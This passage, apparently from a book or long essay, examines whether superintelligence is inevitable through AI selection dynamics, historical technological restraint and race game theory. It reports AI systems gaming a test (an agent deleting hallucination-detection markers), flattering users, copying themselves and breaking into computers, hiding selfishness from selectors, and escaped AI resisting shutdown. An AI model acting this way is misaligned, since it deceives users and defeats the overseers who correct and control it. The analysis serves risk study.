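Even if investors and officials lose interest in better AI, selection could still act on the AI systems themselves, because people copy some systems far more than others and build new ones from existing ones. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it will tend to favour machines that act against human interests.

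### From copying to selfishness

Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. They vary because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different goals. They pass on their features because developers modify earlier systems, imitate those of rivals, and reuse designs and data even when they train a new system from scratch. Some spread more than others because more people want them. None of this requires a machine to copy itself. Web browsers evolved in a similar way. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

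Hendrycks then asks which traits would help an AI system spread. Being useful would help, but so would merely seeming useful, or being hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one system but depends on another for its daily operations, it will probably keep the second longer. A system told not to get caught breaking the law also has more ways to make money than one told never to break it. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

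He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He doesn't call this inevitable, because he thinks careful design, regulation or unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

But selection for selfishness is different from selection for intelligence. Hendrycks expects AI to overtake people largely because research is progressing and computer hardware is much faster than the brain. A system can be hard to remove without being intelligent. Many banks still rely on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, partly because replacing them is expensive and risky.

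The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to apply selection outside biology, makes the difference clear. If copies are exact, the average of any trait changes in each round by:

Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

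Selection can make the average AI system less capable. Suppose 100 firms use system A, which scores 80 on a test of ability, and another 100 use system B, which scores 70 but also runs the payroll. A year later A has 90 users, because it is easy to cancel, and B has 110. This example meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The covariance between a system's score and its growth rate in users is −0.5, so the average score falls from 75 to 74.5.

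### Wolves and dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think selfishness follows. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they argue that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of "natural selection" to show that selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses what reproduces.

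The evolution of dogs meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as the evolution of wolves does, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI is domesticated. People at OpenAI built GPT-5 and decided to release it. It didn't emerge from competition among thousands of slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

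To compare the two kinds of evolution more exactly, they use the "Darwinian spaces" of Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology. Instead of asking whether a population evolves by natural selection, yes or no, he places it on several scales at once. On the scales that matter most here, AI looks quite unlike a typical wild animal:

| Scale | Typical wild animal | AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
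| Source of new variants | Random mutation and mixing of genes | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including rivals' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think the last row matters most, because the traits that spread depend on what the selectors want. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

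Competition might also push AI developers to select for traits they would rather avoid. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets, under pressure from customers, courts and regulators. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of what happens inside it. But breeders' selection wasn't blind, even though they knew nothing about DNA for most of history and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

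The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone notices when a plane crashes, but if a chatbot slowly makes its users more dependent on it, the company may see only that they keep coming back.

A clever AI could also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so natural selection wouldn't explain where its selfishness came from. That is a good reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out selfish aims that arise in some other way during training.

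Domestication has mixed implications for whether superintelligence is inevitable. Deliberate selection can raise intelligence quickly, as with the guppies, but people can also select for other traits.

### If AI systems escape

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could go feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. This could happen if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. After many generations, they could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off, which would be a grave danger. But even then selection might not be blind, since sufficiently intelligent machines could plan their own evolution.

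The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed this in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". According to the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes an argument that the comparison with farm animals isn't reassuring. According to this argument, AI will probably be selected for greater cognitive capacity, which closes the gap that lets people stay in control, whereas breeding cows for more milk does not. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, while companies increasingly want AI that can use computers and spend money.

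They also point out that no central authority controls the copying of models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry answers that medieval crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that one dangerous type will take over.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong even when people stay in charge, because testers can only judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 uses. A thousand tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and if the system is then used a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

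They add that in experiments, AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do it. This makes an escape more plausible, but they acknowledge that it isn't yet evolution. Escaped copies would also have to keep running, vary, and pass on their differences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

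Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral at some point. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. Müller and his co-authors compare imperfect controls to antibiotics, which kill the weaker bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

It isn't clear that this would make escaped AI more intelligent. Spiegelman's RNA became shorter once it only had to copy itself, and a small program that runs on any laptop might similarly spread faster than a huge model that needs a rack of expensive chips. Intelligence would help if escaped systems had to outwit skilled defenders, but hiding well or copying quickly might be an easier way to survive.

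### Machines that make machines

Even if AI never escapes, ordinary buying and selling could favour the wrong machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where profit-seeking firms use AI to produce more AI. Each machine turns electricity, which is scarce, into output. Its software contains a number, h. The first h units of output become new machines with the same software, and anything left over becomes goods for people. Owners can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets.

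Here is an example with invented numbers. Each machine lasts one round and produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output from e units of electricity. There are 100 units of electricity. People get the most goods if there are 100 machines with h = 1. Each machine then receives one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one to replace itself and one of goods. A unit of electricity costs the same as a unit of goods, so the owners break even.

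Now a copying error creates a few machines with h = 1.1, which make 1.1 copies and only 0.9 units of goods. If AI is transparent, buyers can recognise these copies and refuse to pay for them. An owner who runs such a machine earns 0.9 from goods and spends 1 on electricity, so it is better to unplug it. Prices of this kind keep the faulty machines from spreading. (Transparency isn't enough by itself. If buyers pay the same for every kind of machine, the faulty ones still multiply.)

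If AI is a black box, faulty copies sell for as much as good ones, and their owners have no reason to unplug them. While the faulty copies are too rare to affect prices, their number grows by 10% a round, or about a hundredfold in 48 rounds. Ely and Szentes prove that this economy has only one stable outcome. In the example, that outcome has 300 machines sharing the electricity, and each produces only one unit of output, its own replacement, which leaves nothing for people.

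The most surprising result concerns the cases in between. Suppose buyers see an estimate of how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most a in either direction. A good machine makes one copy, so an estimate above 1 + a gives a faulty one away. Even if buyers destroy every copy made by a machine that they catch, faulty machines still spread if:

h × G(1 + a − h) > 1

Here G(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x, so the formula multiplies the number of copies by the chance of escaping notice. If a is 0.1 and larger errors are steadily rarer than small ones, the results are:

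| Extra copies | Chance of being caught | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 1.004 |

Buyers reject the greedy machines but still buy the slightly greedy ones. Ely and Szentes show that this happens for any nonzero a, however small.

Greater accuracy greatly slows the spread, though. Under this harsh treatment, a machine that makes 1% more copies takes about 930 rounds to become a hundred times as common. If the errors are ten times smaller, even the fastest-spreading fault takes about 92,000 rounds to do the same. So even if monitoring can't prevent a bad outcome forever, it may delay it beyond any period people need to plan for.

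The theorem also depends on the largest errors being extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 is equally likely, buyers have a 5% chance of catching a machine with 1% extra copies. Its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so it dies out.

A more important assumption is that nobody can repair the software. Real companies can reinstall a clean version, and would have a strong reason to as their output of goods fell. The danger would be greatest if AI systems wrote their successors and people couldn't tell what had changed.

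The machines that take over in this model differ from those they replace only in making more copies of themselves. They are no better at producing things, and nothing in the model becomes more intelligent. The model shows how competition could fill an economy with AI that is bad for people, which is a different outcome from superintelligence.

### Evolution as a method

Some developers use evolution deliberately. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about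 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Google also says that AlphaEvolve made training its Gemini models 1% faster, so AI has already helped to make better AI, though only slightly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in the same month, applies the method to a coding agent, a program that directs a language model to write and repair software. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the result and keeps it if it works. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages.

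The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout, and only the way the agents used it evolved. By the end of 2025, quite simple agents using newer models scored above 70% on problems from the same collection, so better models turned out to matter at least as much as better agents.

In both systems, people choose what to reward. Boudry makes this point about the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent's results on human-made tests largely decide whether it has offspring. The method therefore selects for whatever the tests measure, just as Avida's programs evolved the functions that earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues saw how this can go wrong when they tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

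Later in 2025, researchers at KAUST, a Saudi university, found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become, so their Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite both the code that does the task and the procedure for improving themselves, but people still supply the tasks.

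*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution in AI, meaning selection among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. In Lamarckian evolution, descendants inherit improvements that their ancestors acquired during their lives. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could do this and also improve itself by design instead of relying on random mutations. That could make AI evolve much faster than animals did. But selecting for superintelligence would require a way to measure it, and nobody has a test that measures it in general. Developers would have to combine many narrower tests and hope that a system that passes them all is also good at everything else.

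### What users select for

Once a model is on sale, customers help decide which features developers keep. Capability clearly matters to them, and price may matter less than one would expect. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, published a study of how people had used them. Models that cost 10% less were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. Cheaper models are often weaker too, so the comparison can't separate the effects of price and quality, but it suggests that many customers will pay for a model that suits them.

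Users also reward things other than capability. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it came second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users had liked the new version in trials, although some expert testers thought it slightly off. Hendrycks had warned two years earlier that training on human approval could produce models that tell people what they want to hear.

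Users can keep a less capable model in service. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which did better on most tests. Many people protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, so the trait that people missed passed to the successor. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users' attachment had kept the model available for six months, but the company still decided when to retire it, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a domesticated system.

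These cases suggest that the public selects for both ability and charm. Businesses that can measure results, such as whether software works, have more reason to select for ability. But even these businesses will favour a more intelligent system only as long as they can see the difference in its work.

### When the selectors lose their influence

People corrected the flattering model quickly because OpenAI needed its users' trust. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that this kind of correction could stop working. Companies currently need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. If AI can do the work more cheaply, both will need people less.

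Firms could replace workers with AI because their competitors do. As wages shrank, people would have less money to spend, and firms would earn more by selling to one another and to the state. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. If most of that came from AI companies instead, officials would have less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to those companies, which could then lobby for further automation. AI might also produce much of the news and entertainment from which people learn what is happening. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, even if no machine ever tried to seize power.

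Oil offers a partial comparison. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive an influx of oil money. However, AI might replace citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, which oil never did in Norway.

This argument is about who controls AI, and it applies even if AI never becomes more than cheap, competent labour. It bears on superintelligence mainly through the premise that nobody can stop the process. Kulveit hopes better coordination will make it easier to stop dangerous technology, but if he and his colleagues are right about disempowerment, stopping it could get harder every year. People would then have their best chance to act while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes.

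## Have societies ever given up a technology that would have paid?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) thinks people have often slowed or left alone valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy, biological weapons and much medical research. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". These forces can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

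Her research group, AI Impacts, then began to collect cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This excludes products that were simply bad and products that would have hurt their own makers.

Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases for the technological temptations project: nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, according to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*. But nobody can charge the whole world for that benefit. Korzekwa says the biggest reason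 to doubt all three cases is that it's unclear who could have collected the money, since an actor who can't collect may hold back without resisting any temptation.

### Human cloning

Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has shown that a cloned person has been born. A company linked to a religious movement claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence.

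*The global governance of human cloning* explains that supporters hoped cloning would help infertile people, and some defended it as a matter of reproductive freedom. So those who stood to gain were a fairly small group of would-be parents and the clinics that would have charged them.

Countries enforce bans on human reproductive cloning mainly through national laws. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* notes that Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in November 2001 while research on cloned embryos stayed legal. The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty because some governments wanted to ban the research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Yet in the United Nations' account of the debate, governments on both sides said they opposed cloning babies, including China and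 India, which voted against the declaration.

This is good evidence that governments can keep the same restriction without a treaty. It's weaker evidence that they could keep it if breaking it were very profitable, because cloning still works badly. In most mammals, only 1–3% of attempts lead to a live birth, and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* gives rates of 2.5% and 1.5% for two successful efforts with monkeys. At the monkey rates, a clinic would need roughly 40 to 67 embryos for each baby.

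Companies clone pets and polo ponies for customers, and some go as far as the law allows with human cells. In a 2026 press release, *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?*, Clonell Therapeutics describes making cloned human embryos for their cells and promises not to put one in a womb. If cloning became safe, implanting the embryo would be the only step left to refuse.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child can pass the change on. Restraint in this field has already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

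A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable genome editing and none expressly allowed it. In July 2026, Japan passed a law adding criminal penalties for transferring an edited embryo to a womb, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. The penalties take effect in July 2027, and basic research remains legal under supervision.

NPR's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) describes two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, that are developing embryo editing. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to persuade Congress to let regulators consider it. Her previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* attributes the closure to a conflict between its founders, so it isn't evidence that the law stopped the company.

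Tie says hundreds of millions of people have the diseases she wants to prevent. Far fewer need embryo editing to prevent them, because most couples at risk can use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. For couples who can't get a baby this way, going without embryo editing is a real loss. NPR met one such couple. Nicole Ezra carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and after several rounds of IVF she and her husband had one healthy embryo, which they lost to a miscarriage.

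Enhancement would be a much bigger market. Other companies already screen embryos for height and predicted IQ, and some supporters of editing openly want smarter children. But no one yet knows how to edit embryos for intelligence, and a child edited that way would take twenty years or more to earn anyone a return, so the ban has not yet had to withstand the strongest commercial pressure.

### Nuclear power

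Nuclear power is the best-documented case of people paying to go without a technology that works. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that shutting half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 anyway. Italy closed all its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. In 2011, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones.

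The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The rules were part of the reason, but engineers led by Philip Eash-Gates found in 2020 that falling productivity on building sites also raised costs.

The value of the nuclear power Americans gave up depends on which fuel they burned instead. AI Impacts supposes that under better rules nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, it would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year. If it instead replaced natural gas, which has since overtaken coal, it would directly save almost no money, and the number of lives saved would be closer to 2,000 a year.

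Much of the benefit would have gone to the public as cleaner air, not to the utilities that buy power stations, which had cheap alternatives. Restraint was also self-reinforcing, because builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply by making more of it. If each doubling of the total built cuts the price by 20%, an industry that stops after two doublings has a price 56% higher than one that completes four.

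France and other countries openly kept building reactors, so no one needed to break these bans in secret. Some refusals are now being reversed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. Nuclear power shows that a democracy can turn down a useful technology for decades, but humanity as a whole never gave it up.

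### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which had run since the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,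 defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Korzekwa calls this programme the best example of a government secretly doing what others consider unethical. It is the most worrying precedent for any ban on superintelligence, because a treaty with nearly universal support did not stop one of its own sponsors from violating it for about two decades.

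The American decision was also partly self-interested. Nixon's government had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers worried that biological weapons, being cheap, would mostly help poorer countries. The Soviet programme produced weapons but no known military gain, so the armed forces that gave up biological weapons may have lost little.

### Mirror life

The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms build their proteins from the left-handed kind and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that natural predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They recommended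 that nobody create one unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe.

Several of them had been working towards a mirror cell themselves, so they were giving up their own research. Drug companies might also have gained from a mirror bacterium, which could produce mirror molecules in bulk. These molecules last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. But chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell, and the warning didn't call for that work to stop.

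Enforcement so far depends mainly on scientists and their funders. Nobody is known to have gone ahead with the work, but this is weak evidence so far, since the scientists who raised the concern thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The case is more useful as an example of timing, because they acted before there was a product, an industry or a rival to catch up with. The harm they feared would also affect whoever made the bacterium.

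### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them at the time, and nine have them today.

Whether this counts as restraint depends on the question. If the question is whether people could refrain from building the weapon, they failed at the first opportunity. They failed again with the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to build one. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead a few months later. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

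The record on the spread of nuclear weapons is much better. Most of the thirty or so states that explored building one gave up. *On Inevitability* points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted nuclear weapons. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections, export controls, American promises of protection and occasional air strikes all helped limit the spread. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too gloomy, in which case restraint deserves less credit than the gap between his 25 nuclear states and the actual nine suggests.

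The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is of the first kind, so limiting superintelligence to nine owners would not disprove it.

### Does restraint fail when the advantage is decisive?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held some technologies back. They argue that countries can do without nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so we can learn little from a single generation without it. They expect attempts to prevent a technology to fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Their main example is nuclear weapons. They also cite Britain's failure to stop its industrial machinery from being smuggled abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within five years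 in the 1990s.

The explanation depends on whether a good substitute existed and whether success would bring an edge over rivals within, say, five years. People could have judged both at the time. Drago's complaint that the explanation can't be tested would be serious if Mechanize could only say afterwards which technologies were decisive.

| Technology | Good substitute? | Edge within five years? | What happened |
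|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | For most infertile couples | No | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable editing | For most couples at risk | No | Three children, then a halt |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No, plants take too long to build | Some countries gave it up |
| Mirror bacteria | For many uses | No | Nobody has made one |
| Biological weapons | For states with nuclear weapons | Disputed | America stopped, the Soviet Union didn't |
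| Nuclear weapons | Only an ally's | Yes | Nine states have them, most others abstain |

People have mostly given up technologies they could do without. The first four rows fit Mechanize's account well, and nobody needs hindsight to fill them in, so Drago's charge is too strong.

The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear arsenals, but in the same years their officials came to opposite conclusions about whether the same biological weapons were worth having. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviets also assumed that Nixon was lying and that the American programme had continued in secret. If two superpowers couldn't agree on whether a weapon was decisive, an outsider will often be unable to tell in advance.

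Nuclear weapons are the only clear case of a decisive technology in the table, and most countries that could have built them didn't. Mechanize can answer that an American security guarantee was a substitute for having the weapons, which is plausible for West Germany or South Korea but less so for Sweden and Switzerland, which had no formal ally. So the claim that restraint always fails against a decisive advantage rests mostly on the first builders of one weapon, who were at war.

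Smuggled machines and encryption software are weak evidence about whether societies can give up a technology, because both already existed when governments tried to contain them. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread. An inventor needs capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, while someone copying the invention can start from a finished design.

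By these two tests, AI that could do most jobs looks decisive. It is less clear whether superintelligence would be, because many employers could use cheap AI of roughly human ability as a good substitute, though an army that fears a rival could not.

### Forgotten successes and young bans

Any list of cases like these is a poor sample, because technologies that people abandon early leave few traces and historians probably miss many of them. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people at the time thought many of these technologies were inevitable.

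But a search for restraint will also turn up cases that only resemble it, such as projects that engineers dropped because they didn't work. Maas says many of his cases need much more investigation. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes airships among its unexamined candidates, but airships tended to burn and soon had to compete with better aeroplanes.

Time creates a bias in the same direction, because every ban looks successful until somebody breaks it. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year still has a 55% chance of lasting thirty years, so thirty years without a cloned baby can't show that there will never be one. The Biological Weapons Convention looked more successful in 1985 than it does now because the breach was still secret.

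These biases don't cancel out neatly. Restraint is probably more common than most people think, because some cases are missing, but it is probably less durable than the lists suggest, because some of the bans are recent. Durability matters more to a claim that something will never happen.

### How AI compares

AI looks easier to restrain than most of these technologies in two respects, its high cost and the small number of people who could build it. He Jiankui needed only a small team and a cooperative clinic. North Korea built a nuclear bomb despite being one of the poorest countries in the world. The most capable AI models cost so much that only American and Chinese developers are in the race, as *On Inevitability* stresses. That barrier may weaken, since the cost of matching any given model has fallen quickly.

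A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose isn't visible from outside. Korzekwa points out that it soon becomes obvious when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, while a data centre that trains an AI may look like one that updates a search engine. Inspectors would have to see inside, as they do at nuclear sites but never could at Biopreparat's laboratories.

A technology is much harder to give up when it pays off quickly. Responding to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader argued that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, far sooner than the builder of a reactor. AI developers can also charge for most of what they sell, unlike someone who cools the planet. And AI already has a rich industry to defend it, which cloning and mirror life lacked when scientists decided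 not to pursue them.

It is also unclear whether limits on selling AI would slow its development the way limits on building reactors slowed nuclear power. Korzekwa suspects that a developer could make a lot of progress towards dangerous systems while releasing very little.

Grace raises the possibility that a superintelligence would probably destroy whoever switched it on. If so, it would have no value to its builder, and giving it up would be no sacrifice, as with mirror bacteria. But the danger will deter the people able to build it only if they believe it is real, and the companies now spending the most evidently expect to benefit.

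AI also leaves much less room for error. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be enough. The response to He Jiankui was a success by ordinary standards, since he went to prison and no one is known to have followed him, but it came after the first gene-edited babies had been born.

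## Can the competitors agree to stop?

A ban on superintelligence would have to bind every developer, and Vinge thought competition made that hopeless, since each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if both sides would be better off if they both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and disputes it. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the racers think racing is.

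### One race at two levels of danger

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 4 from ordinary AI. The first to build superintelligence wins a prize of 10. If only one races, it wins the prize, and if both race, each has an equal chance of winning. If there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and each developer loses 20, even one that held back.

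Start with a 10% chance of disaster if one developer races and 20% if both do. A lone racer expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while the other developer expects −2. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. With A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −2, 7 |
| A races | 7, −2 | 0, 0 |

Racing is better for A in both columns, and B is in the same position. So both race and get nothing, although they could have had 4 each.

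Now raise the chances of disaster to 30% and 40%:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −6, 1 |
| A races | 1, −6 | −5, −5 |

If B holds back, A now earns 4 by holding back too, but only 1 by racing. If B races, A still does slightly better by racing. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Both developers racing and both holding back are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will.

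If a second racer always adds ten percentage points to the risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when a lone racer's risk is below 20% and a stag hunt when it is between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

But each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger, so one that thinks the danger is low can start a race that all the others would rather avoid. If A believes the first table and B believes the second, A will race whatever B does, and B will race too because it expects A to.

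Inspections can deter even an optimistic developer from cheating. Suppose the developers in the first table agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance c of detecting cheating early enough for the other developer to join the race on equal terms. A developer that cheats then expects a payoff of 7 × (1 − c). If c is above about 43%, this is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement. Inspections that detect cheating too late for the other developer to catch up have no deterrent effect.

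### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that no team can opt out of. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of care.

The outcome also depends on enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival who succeeds safely. At full enmity, it minds this as much as a disaster. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model's equations then give these average chances of disaster:

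| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when teams know more about each other's progress. If two teams know they are almost level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until hardly any are left. A team that knows it is well ahead can take precautions and still win, but only if they slow it by less than its lead. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk a lot. With two fully informed teams, the risk falls from 67% to 42% if each values a rival's safe success half as much as its own.

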